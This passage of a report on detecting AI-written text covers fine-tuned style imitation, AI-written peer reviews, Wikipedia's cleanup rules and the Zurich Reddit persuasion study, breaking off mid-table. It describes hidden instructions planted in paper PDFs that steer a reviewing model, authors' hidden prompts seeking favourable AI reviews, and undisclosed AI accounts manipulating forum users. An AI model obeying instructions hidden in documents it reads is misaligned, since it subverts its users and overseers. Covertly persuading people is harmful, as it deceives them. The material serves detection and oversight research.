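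Fine-tuning reversed the MFA writers' preferences on both questions. General readers had already liked the prompted models' prose slightly better than the human prose, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30.

The effect on detectors was even larger. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to 0%. There was only one fine-tuned passage for each of the 30 authors, so Pangram's 3% is a single passage. If these passages were a random sample, the true detection rate could be as high as about 15% for Pangram and 10% for GPTZero, still far below their rates on the prompted passages. Both detectors were 2025 versions, and their developers may since have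 trained them on similar text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for the reason in features such as clichés. Before fine-tuning, MFA writers tended to like passages less when their detector scores were higher, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning evidently removed many of the clichés, but they had explained only a modest part of the readers' dislike.

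The experiment also tested only one of the four combinations of ideas and prose. The instructions described what happened in a real author's passage, so the ideas came largely from a person and the model supplied the words. The experiment therefore can't show how readers or detectors would respond if a fine-tuned model had to invent the events or build an argument itself.

Training GPT-4o to copy one author's style and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, excluding the human work of turning passages into a book. A recent model may need no extra training to imitate people who have written a great deal online. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of Reddit users and asked it to write two comments in each person's style, then asked the same model to name the author. It attributed at least one imitation to the person imitated for 74 (45%) of the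 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments. Whether another model or a human reader would make the same mistake is unknown.

### The risk to practised readers

Chakrabarty's readers judged the passages' quality and style, not whether a person or a machine wrote them. A reader may prefer a passage and still suspect that a machine wrote it, so the results don't show that people failed to recognise the AI passages. The paper cites a report in *The New Yorker* in which even accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. This is the closest evidence so far of such a failure, but novelists aren't necessarily practised at spotting AI prose.

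Training a model on a single author may still make its text harder for practised annotators to detect. Paraphrasing left plenty of the AI vocabulary they looked for, but this training can weaken their clues in vocabulary, sentence structure and grammar at once, because the model learns that author's choices in place of its usual ones. An annotator who knows how GPT-4o usually writes may then know very little about how the retrained version writes.

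Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, describe the annotators' skill as unaffected by paraphrasing and humanizing, and argue that students and teachers should learn it. The majority vote was unaffected, but a model given instructions but no extra training fooled Annotator 3.

Fine-tuning might not remove clues that depend partly on content, such as tidy conclusions, if the model has to supply that content. Longer texts might contain more clues, and an annotator who received feedback on a few imitations might learn what they have in common.

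No published experiment appears to have given practised annotators text from a model fine-tuned on one author and asked them who wrote it. A fair test would use current models and mix their output with the author's real work. It would also need to include essays or reports, since a supervisor is more likely to receive a fake argument in a colleague's style than imitation fiction.

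## Peer review for two 2026 machine-learning conferences

Supervisors can also have a model write their judgements for them. In peer review, researchers list the strengths and weaknesses of someone else's paper and score it, and a journal or conference uses these reviews to decide what to publish. If a reviewer uploads the paper to a chatbot and submits its review, the editor receives a model's reasoning while believing that a specialist has examined the work.

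Two large machine-learning conferences faced this problem in 2026. For the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a detector company estimated how many reviews a model had written. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap for individual reviewers.

### Suspicious reviews at ICLR

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. The conference publishes its reviews online, so in November 2025 authors could read reviews of other papers as well as their own. Many complained of long, vague reviews that seemed to have been written by a chatbot.

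*ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects some of the examples authors shared. One reviewer objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another complained that key information was missing when it was in the paper. A third pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its introductory remarks.

Those remarks are close to proof that a model wrote the text, but the other examples are much weaker evidence. A tired person can overlook a paragraph, and overworked reviewers wrote vague reviews long before ChatGPT. Authors also have a motive to believe that a critical reviewer never read their paper. Like the ordinary readers in earlier experiments, they seldom learn whether they guessed correctly.

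*Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* describes a similar case from the other conference. A researcher received a review with more than twenty numbered weaknesses, the lowest possible score and the highest possible confidence. Some criticisms were fair, while others were based on misreadings of the paper or were too vague to answer. The researcher was almost certain that a model had helped write the review, but admitted having no proof.

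### Pangram's scan

The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would analyse all the ICLR reviews, and the company Pangram accepted. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, describes how Pangram used EditLens, its detector for AI editing, to sort every review into one of five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated.

It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement, which could be as little as light editing. (Emi gives the total as 70,000 reviews, but this must be a rounded figure, since 15,899 is 21% of about 76,000.)

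To measure false alarms, Emi also ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited. Even if the rate of false "fully AI-generated" labels in the new reviews were 1%, far higher than this check suggests, false labels would account for at most about 760 of the 15,899 reviews, and the fully AI-generated share would still be around 20%.

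The check doesn't test how well EditLens separates fully AI-generated reviews from heavily edited ones, because the 2022 reviews contained no AI editing. The distinction matters because ICLR let reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar. If a reviewer wrote detailed notes in rough English and had a model turn them into a review, EditLens might class the review as fully AI-generated. In the IdeaLens tests, Pangram similarly flagged most of the documents written from human outlines. The 21% is therefore an estimate of how often a model wrote the prose. The share of reviewers who also left the criticism to a model could be considerably lower.

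The estimate also comes from the company that sells the detector, and Emi ends the article by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. Independent audits support Pangram's low false positive rate on human text, which makes the estimate more credible, but the auditors did not repeat this scan.

### Scores and length

Reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores on average. Emi concludes that reviewers were letting the model judge the papers, since people who used it only for wording should have given the same scores as everyone else.

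The averages alone don't show that using a model affects a reviewer's scores. Reviewers who use a model may differ from other reviewers in ways that also affect their scores. For instance, they may know less about the topic and hesitate to reject a paper they don't fully understand. They may also have received different papers.

Other evidence on scores is mixed. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted, and these tended to recommend papers more strongly. But *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* mentions earlier analyses in which AI-generated reviews were harsher. It also describes a promising paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labelled 100% AI-generated. An author therefore can't tell much about whether AI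 wrote a suspicious review from how kind or hostile it is.

### How ICLR responded

ICLR already required reviewers to disclose any use of models and held them responsible for what they submitted. After the complaints, it announced that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews needed a closer look. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews, would then identify the poor ones. Reviewers who had posted false claims or made-up references could have their own papers rejected.

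The organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Requiring agreement should greatly reduce false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 human reviews, either one alone would produce about 76 false flags in 76,000 reviews. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same review about once in a million reviews. The real rate is probably higher, because a person whose style resembles a model's could mislead both.

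A flag alone did not lead to punishment. Area chairs treated it as one sign of low quality, as they would a very short review, and ICLR said it would remove reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews. The organisers did not want to penalise reviewers who had used a model for the writing but made sound judgements. Their retrospective does not give the number of reviews that both detectors flagged, so readers can't use it to check Pangram's 21%.

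Judging a review by its quality avoids the question of who wrote it, but takes time. Emi cites Alex Imas, co-author of the 2025 detector audit, who argues that assessing an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. An area chair with a dozen papers can quickly spot an invented reference, but may need hours to work out whether a plausible objection to a proof is correct.

### ICML's two policies

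Reviewers and authors disagreed about whether to allow models in peer review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, describe a survey in which about 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some use. About half wanted their own papers reviewed under a ban. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so these shares are rough, but the organisers offered two policies in response to them.

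| Use of a language model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept in the paper | Banned | Allowed |
| Find related work | Banned | Allowed |
| Polish the finished review | Banned | Allowed |
| Summarise the paper | Banned | Banned |
| List strengths and weaknesses | Banned | Banned |
| Suggest questions for the authors | Banned | Banned |
| Write the review | Banned | Banned |

Policy A made an exception for models that people use without meaning to, such as those built into search engines and spell checkers. According to ICML, Policy B let reviewers upload a paper only to a service that wouldn't train on it and would keep the data for a limited time.

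Policy B allowed AI prose but required human ideas. Agarwal and colleagues recognised that allowing AI polishing would rule out some detection tools. Even IdeaLens, which is designed to detect AI ideas, wrongly flags too many polished reviews for its results to justify punishing anyone.

Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and the organisers matched papers with reviewers accordingly. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable, so any reviewer under Policy A who used a model had broken a rule they had agreed to.

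### Planted phrases

ICML's organisers enforced Policy A with a method based on the work of Rao and colleagues. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain the procedure:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. They drew two phrases at random for each paper.
3. They put an instruction in the paper's PDF that a model would read but a person would not see. It told the model to include both phrases in its review.
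4. They searched the reviews by Policy A reviewers for the two phrases belonging to each paper.
5. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had found the hidden instruction and was only reporting it.

Two phrases can form a very large number of pairs:

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

The probability of drawing any particular pair is therefore about 1 in 14.4 billion, so the organisers could describe it as less than one in ten billion. If a person's review happened to contain exactly two phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they were the two drawn for that paper would be the same.

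A review with more of the phrases has a higher chance of a false match. If it contains *k* of them, the chance is:

*k*(*k* − 1) ÷ (170,000 × 169,999)

With ten phrases, that is still only about 1 in 320 million.

The organisers also had to allow for the number of reviews, since more reviews meant more chances of a false match. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000. The 795 reviews they flagged were about 1% of the total, so there were roughly 80,000 reviews. If each had contained exactly two dictionary phrases, the probability of any false match would have been about 1 in 180,000. The organisers' figure is higher, presumably because many reviews contained more than two.

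These probabilities come from the organisers' random draw, so a reviewer who writes like a model is no more likely than anyone else to guess the two phrases. Rao and colleagues give this as the main advantage over detectors that rely on style. A style detector may have a low average error rate but still repeatedly flag someone who naturally writes like a model. Its error rate can also change as people pick up habits from AI text.

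A smaller set of phrases would have given much weaker protection against chance matches. In one version of the method, Rao and colleagues had models begin a review with one of 1,200 ordinary openings, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". If 10,000 people each started with one of those openings, about eight would match the assigned one by chance. Another version used an invented citation with 109,989 possible combinations of surname and year. Models included the citation in 98.6% of reviews when the instruction was in white text. Over 94% of watermarked reviews kept their planted text after another model paraphrased them, so paraphrasing that hides a model's style can leave this kind of evidence intact.

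### The rejections and what they missed

In March 2026, ICML announced that it had found planted phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and it deleted those reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had used a model in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

ICML requires each paper's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were nominated reviewers, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers they had been nominated for, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also punished their co-authors, who may have known nothing about the reviews.

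The true number of violations must be higher than 795, because the method mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer into the review form. Most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Reviewers could find and delete the instruction, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. They could also edit out the phrases without knowing what they were, or ask a model for a list of weaknesses and write them up themselves.

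An anonymous survey suggests that the method missed many violations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of responding Policy A reviewers said they had used a model despite the ban. The method caught 506 people, only about 3% of ICML's more than 17,000 reviewers under both policies. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since even asking a chatbot to explain one equation broke Policy A. The survey had 1,486 responses, and those who chose to answer may not have been typical.

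Policy B was no easier to enforce. In the same survey, 36.5% of reviewers under Policy B admitted at least one use that it explicitly banned. Agarwal and colleagues had said beforehand that they would have to trust reviewers to obey parts of the policy.

Dudík's study also included an experiment that bears on Emi's argument about scores. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one policy or the other. Reviews under Policy B were 5.5–7% longer, but the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. This is better evidence of cause than Pangram's averages, because the two groups should have been alike at the start. But it measures the effect of the policies, and many people under Policy A used models anyway. The effect of handing an entire review to a model could be much larger. (Dudík was one of the chairs who designed the policies.)

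### What each method can prove

Pangram's scan is most useful for estimating how common AI-written reviews are. ICML's method can't give that estimate, because nobody knows what share of AI users it catches. The 795 reviews it caught could be half of about 1,600 violations or a tenth of about 8,000.

The planted phrases are better evidence against an individual reviewer than a flag from Pangram, though a flag can be strong evidence about the prose. If a fifth of reviews were AI-written and Pangram wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human-written reviews, well over 99% of its flags would be correct. But an accused reviewer could reply that they naturally write like a model, or that a model only polished their own points. The polishing defense would not help a Policy A reviewer whose text contained the planted phrases, because that policy banned polishing too.

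Neither method shows whether the reviewer thought about the paper. For example, three people might review the same submission. Ana reads it for a day, decides the experiment is too small, and uploads the PDF with her notes for a model to write the review. Ben glances at the abstract and types two careless paragraphs himself. Carla asks a chatbot for weaknesses and puts them into her own words. Both methods could catch Ana, even though she did the most thinking, and both would probably miss Ben and Carla.

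ICML made no claim about the quality of the reviews it removed or the reviewers' intentions. Ana might have an innocent reason for using a model, such as lacking confidence in her English or wanting to hide her writing style now that models can identify many anonymous reviewers. She would have some reason to worry about being identified, since ICLR received reports of threats and harassment after someone leaked its reviewers' identities during the 2026 review process.

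AI-written reviews can also be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had judged to be unusually good. They found that the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reports on 119 *BMJ Open* articles contained more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

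If a conference wants AI reviews, it can request them openly. King and Worthington note that another large conference, AAAI-26, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. An undisclosed AI review is a problem even when it is good, because the area chair counts it as a separate specialist's opinion and may then treat two reviews from the same model as independent judgements.

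### The dispute over hidden prompts

In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, also put hidden instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. They banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes the objections that followed.

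Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the trust on which reviewing depends. The method could also harm innocent authors. When Auer converted papers into Word documents, some of the instructions became visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had inserted them to influence its review. He reversed this after finding instructions in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit, but other reviewers may not have realised their mistake.

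His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors had put hidden prompts in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. ICML's organisers called that misconduct in a 2025 statement, but accepted hidden prompts meant to detect AI reviewing (reproduced in Willison, 2025). A reviewer who finds an unexplained instruction may have trouble telling who put it there.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. She also said that people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the most visible part of the system.

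The phrases in the NeurIPS prompts included "The claims of the paper", which anyone might write. If every paper had the same phrases, ICML's calculation wouldn't apply, because it depends on drawing each paper's phrases separately and at random from a large dictionary. The NeurIPS organisers said they couldn't discuss the details without making the method less effective. They also said they had replied to every reviewer who noticed a prompt and told them not to penalise the paper.

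Nihar Shah, who led the detection effort at ICML and co-wrote the paper by Rao and colleagues, defended the approach as "viable and feasible". He reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text without any effort of their own. He has an interest in the method's success, but ICML's results show that it can catch hundreds of people. The objection about trust is harder to answer with numbers, but ICML had a better reply than most conferences would, because its Policy A reviewers had accepted the ban when they could have asked for the other policy.

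### Later policies

ICLR has since changed its rules for reviewers. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which covers the 2027 conference, requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The authors won't see this material, but senior organisers can compare it with the final review. A large difference counts as misrepresentation.

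This gives the organisers evidence about where the ideas came from, which a finished review could not provide. Ana could show that the criticism about the small experiment was in her notes before she gave them to a model. A dishonest reviewer could still have a model write the "original" assessment or hide the use of a model entirely. ICLR bans both and reserves the right to use detectors as well as the original assessments to find violations.

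NeurIPS 2026 used a detector more aggressively, on position papers rather than reviews. These papers argue for a view about the field, and NeurIPS requires people to write most of the text. It also asks reviewers to promise not to write their reviews with AI. The organisers ran Pangram on the submissions and decided to reject 178 of them (18.4%), 77 on the detector's score alone. For another 123, they told authors to provide evidence of their own work, such as a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI.

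The organisers had first checked Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and it found no substantial AI use in any of them. A sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 2%, though the larger audits suggest the true rate is much lower. The organisers also used shorter sections of text and high cutoffs to avoid penalising light editing.

NeurIPS is also studying reviewers who agree to have their work with a model recorded. In its *ai reviewing experiment*, the organisers log every prompt and response. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how much guidance each participant had for using the model. The logs could show which criticisms came from the reviewer and which came from the model, but participants may work more carefully than usual because they know they are being recorded.

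## Wikipedia editors and AI-written articles

Almost anyone can add text to Wikipedia, and its volunteer editors often know only a contributor's username. Conference organisers, by contrast, know who their reviewers are and can ask them for notes or chat logs. In 2023 some Wikipedia editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair AI-written passages.

In August 2025, editors of the English-language Wikipedia let administrators quickly delete the most obvious AI-written pages. In March 2026, they banned using models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia.

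Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran the detectors GPTZero and Binoculars on new articles, with cutoffs that flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, or more than 50 in every 1,000, of which people had probably written about ten. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

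### The guide to signs

Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public list of features they have seen in AI-written text, called "Signs of AI writing", which is advice, not policy. Some signs concern formatting and citations, but many concern content, especially inflated claims of importance. One 2024 edit described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain".

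According to the volunteers, models tend to produce statistically common text, so they replace unusual facts with praise that would suit many subjects. In their example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry".

The signs have changed as the models have:

| Period | Signs that volunteers often saw |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | Stock phrases such as "stands as a testament", and closing sections on why the subject matters |
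| 2025 | Lists of three, "not X but Y" sentences, and lists of the news outlets that had covered the subject |
| October 2026 | Markdown (the symbols chatbots use for formatting), AI-written notes explaining an edit, disclaimers about which sources were available, vague claims of a connection, and remarks about media coverage |

Much of the first two rows comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a French summary of an interview with Ellia Lebleu, one of the project's founders. AI agents wrote the summary and nobody read it before publication, but the dated examples in the guide fit the same pattern. According to the summary, behaviour is also a clue, and an editor who produces five articles of several thousand words in five minutes will attract suspicion however the articles read.

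The volunteers advise readers of the guide not to rely solely on detectors, which can misclassify text that is paraphrased, unusually formatted or written by a new model. They are just as sceptical of unaided judgement, and cite some of the experiments on ordinary readers and practised annotators described earlier. Readers can test their own judgement with a quiz on whether passages are AI-written.

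They also ask editors not to treat signs of AI writing as the problem, because deleting "pivotal" from a false sentence leaves it false and makes the error harder for the next volunteer to notice.

### Speedy deletion under G15

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, editors adopted criterion G15, which lets an administrator delete certain AI-written pages without that discussion. They reasoned that people could generate bogus articles much faster than the community could remove them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

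Leftover chatbot text is one ground for speedy deletion, for example "Here is your Wikipedia article on" at the top of a page, or a remark about when the model's training ended. Another is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or has nothing to do with the subject. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article. Stylistic habits, such as overusing "moreover", can't justify speedy deletion on their own, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, and neither can a high score from a detector.

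An invented example shows why the criterion is so narrow. Suppose 5% of new articles are AI-written, and the word "crucial" appears in 30% of those and 10% of the human ones. Only 14% of the articles containing "crucial" would be AI-written. Now suppose leftover chatbot remarks appear in 1% of AI articles and one in a million human ones. More than 99% of the articles containing them would be AI-written, although the sign would miss 99% of AI articles. Because the rule skips discussion, editors have accepted missing many AI articles so that few human ones are wrongly flagged.

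Objective signs are also easy for a second person to check. A modern ISBN, the number that identifies a book, has 13 digits. If you multiply them alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results, the total must be a multiple of 10. A made-up number has a one-in-ten chance of passing this test. People mistype ISBNs too, so a single bad number proves little, but a list of five books that no library has ever held is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

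Leftover chatbot text also suggests that the person who submitted the page had not even proofread it, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. The deletion criterion originally covered "LLM-generated pages without human review". The volunteers' policy overview, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, describes these as pages that only a model could plausibly have produced and that nobody seems to have reviewed properly. By October 2026 the criterion had been renamed "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". The new wording fits the March 2026 ban, under which checking a model-written article no longer makes it acceptable.

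### One article from suspicion to decision

Most suspicious articles contain no such giveaway. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes the steps the project's cleanup guide recommends for them. Here is how those steps might apply to an invented article about the Tolvane Canal, a disused waterway in Cornwall.

1. **Suspicion.** A volunteer notices asterisks around some words, which is how chatbots mark bold type but not how Wikipedia does. The article also describes the canal as vital to the region's industrial heritage. A detector gives it a score of 96%.
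2. **A check for G15.** The article has no leftover chatbot text. Its three references, a county history, a newspaper report and an engineering paper, all exist and seem relevant. The volunteer can't request speedy deletion, whatever the detector's score.
3. **The sources.** The article cites the county history for an opening date of 1824 and a total of 14 locks. The book mentions the canal once, to record that its owners went bankrupt. The newspaper report turns out to be about another canal. Of 11 sentences with a citation, nine have no support in the source.
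4. **The edit history.** The same account created four other articles that afternoon. The volunteer asks its owner how they wrote them, and the owner replies that a chatbot drafted them from a list of sources.
5. **The decision.** The volunteer cuts the article to the two supported sentences and reports the other four to a noticeboard, where more volunteers can help check them.

An administrator could have deleted the article that day if it had begun with "Here is your Wikipedia article on the Tolvane Canal". The volunteer could have removed the nine sentences even if the owner had denied using AI, because the sentences broke a rule that applies to everyone.

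The volunteers have found cases like this. 林 describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real German and French publications, but both were off-topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

Checking every sentence takes a long time, so Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of edits by someone with a record of AI use without examining each one. A public discussion must justify the removal, and the edits must match the timing and pattern of those very likely to be AI-generated. Editors can also propose deleting articles that the person wrote almost alone. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator decides whether to delete them.

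This can remove accurate text, including text the person wrote unaided. But anyone may restore the text after checking it against its sources and fixing any problems. So whoever wants to keep the text, rather than the volunteers who found it, has to verify it.

### Wiki Education's 2025 review

The best evidence on how often AI-written articles misrepresent their sources comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education ran Pangram on the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

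Only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, or about 12, contained invented sources, which was fewer than expected. The others cited real publications that seemed relevant. But more than two-thirds of the 178 failed verification, meaning that a cited source did not contain the information attributed to it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

At least 119 articles had this problem, about ten times as many as had fake sources. G15's test for invented references would therefore miss most of them. A quick look at the reference list would miss them too, because the problem is visible only when someone opens the source.

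Wiki Education gives no comparable figure for the articles Pangram didn't flag. People also misread sources or cite a page from memory, so without that figure the review can't show how much worse the AI-written articles were. The staff knew they were checking suspected AI text, which may have made them stricter. Still, students who read a source before writing about it would probably fail on far fewer than "nearly every cited sentence".

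The problem seems to have lasted into 2026. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said at a September event that models could find accurate facts and suggest good sources, but that matching a claim to a source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) also quotes Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, who found a verification failure in every flagged text from his courses.

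In autumn 2025 Wiki Education began running Pangram on participants' edits almost as they made them, and emailing participants whose edits it flagged. About 5% of 6,357 new editors triggered an alert on a live article. Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education had expected 25% to add AI text. The emails and training may well have helped, but there was no comparison group, and students who had learned to disguise AI text from Pangram would also have lowered the count. Pangram provided its service free.

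Flagged text could return to Wikipedia if the instructor confirmed that it was accurate and found each fact in the cited source. A student who had written every word could therefore get the text restored without proving who wrote it. When instructors checked work that students swore was their own, many found that the sources didn't support it.

### Why source checks work for any author

A wrong opening date for a canal misinforms readers equally whether a chatbot invented it or a local historian misremembered it, and checking the source catches both mistakes. This check doesn't depend on how common AI text is or on how the latest model writes, and a second volunteer can repeat it by opening the same page.

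Checking citations suits Wikipedia particularly well because its rules forbid original research, so every idea in an article should come from a published source. In a report on whether a clinical trial should go ahead, by contrast, a citation check would test the facts but not the judgement that connects them.

A Wikipedia volunteer checking an article may not have access to an expensive book it cites, and an article can have sources that support every sentence and still leave out everything unfavourable to its subject. 林 mentions a volunteer's AI tool that looks for citations that don't match the text, but Lebleu says the tool also makes mistakes.

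The source may also be unreliable. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes lead to 2,187 French-language news sites that the magazine Next had identified as largely AI-generated. A claim can match such a page and still be false. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) announces a moderation tool that Next and Wikimédia France have developed to deal with these sites.

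Source checks also cannot enforce all of the March 2026 ban. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that one of the ban's aims is to protect a "purely human-written corpus". An accurate article written by a model would pass every source check, so editors who want that kind of corpus still need to know whether a human wrote each article.

### Detectors on real editing tasks

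AI text is harder to detect when people use models for small, specific tasks. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSM-Bench* that most tests use general requests such as "Write an article about machine learning", while Wikipedia editors often ask for something specific, such as a summary. They built a test from common editing tasks, covering several languages and models. Detectors' average accuracy was 10–40% lower than on earlier tests. If those are percentage points, a detector that scored 90% before would score 50–80% on this test.

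A general request leaves the content, order and emphasis to the model, so its habits affect all three. A summary of two paragraphs about a canal has to follow those paragraphs, so the model's habits affect it less. Edited text also differs in style from text that a model generates from scratch.

Quaremba and colleagues found that detectors trained on editing tasks also worked on general requests, but those trained only on general requests didn't work on editing tasks because they had learned to rely on superficial features. They conclude that most detectors are still unreliable on sites like Wikipedia. Wiki Education's good experience with Pangram is compatible with this conclusion, because its test on old articles, which found no false alarms, couldn't measure how many AI-written summaries a detector misses.

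### Hidden signs and false accusations

The guide is public, so people who want to evade it can paste it into a chatbot and tell the chatbot to avoid everything on the list. When Russell and colleagues tried this with their annotators' clues, the results fooled one annotator, but the majority vote was still correct, a safeguard that a Wikipedia volunteer working alone doesn't have.

Keeping the list secret would also cause problems. New volunteers would have nothing to learn from, and an accused editor couldn't see or challenge the evidence. The list also goes out of date whether or not anyone exploits it. The volunteers wrote in a December 2025 version of Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" that polished AI text can lack the surface defects but keep the deeper problems. Removing every stock phrase from the Tolvane article would still leave nine sentences that fail verification.

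The list could also lead to false accusations, since models learned many of these features from people. The volunteers note that the same features appear in editorials, blogs and fan fiction, and that people are picking up models' vocabulary. According to the guide, practised annotators catch 90% of AI texts and wrongly flag 3.3% of human ones. If 5% of new articles were AI-written, a volunteer with that accuracy would correctly flag 45 in every 1,000 articles and wrongly flag about 31. Most would-be volunteers are probably less accurate.

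In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly their own work. Formal complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, had so far failed. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but it shows how hard it can be for people to prove they wrote something.

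Some flags correctly identify AI text that came from someone other than the flagged editor. Several Wiki Education participants triggered alerts when they copied a passage from an existing article as a starting point for their own edits and the passage contained AI text added by an earlier editor. Pangram also wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose, so the staff turned off the alert emails for those exercises.

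Nobody appears to have published a count of pages deleted under G15, or an estimate of how many of those deletions were mistakes. Wikipedia's deletion log is public, so a researcher could count the pages. Identifying the mistakes would be harder, because only administrators and a few others can read deleted pages.

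## The Reddit persuasion experiment and public debate

A Wikipedia volunteer can check an article against its sources, whoever wrote it, but much of the evidence in online debates is personal experience that nobody can check. Readers have to trust that the person describing it exists. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly tested how well AI accounts could persuade people in such debates on Reddit.

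The team chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆). The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

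### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their procedure in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*:

1. A model discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.
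3. The models produced 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

### Three to six times the human rate

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
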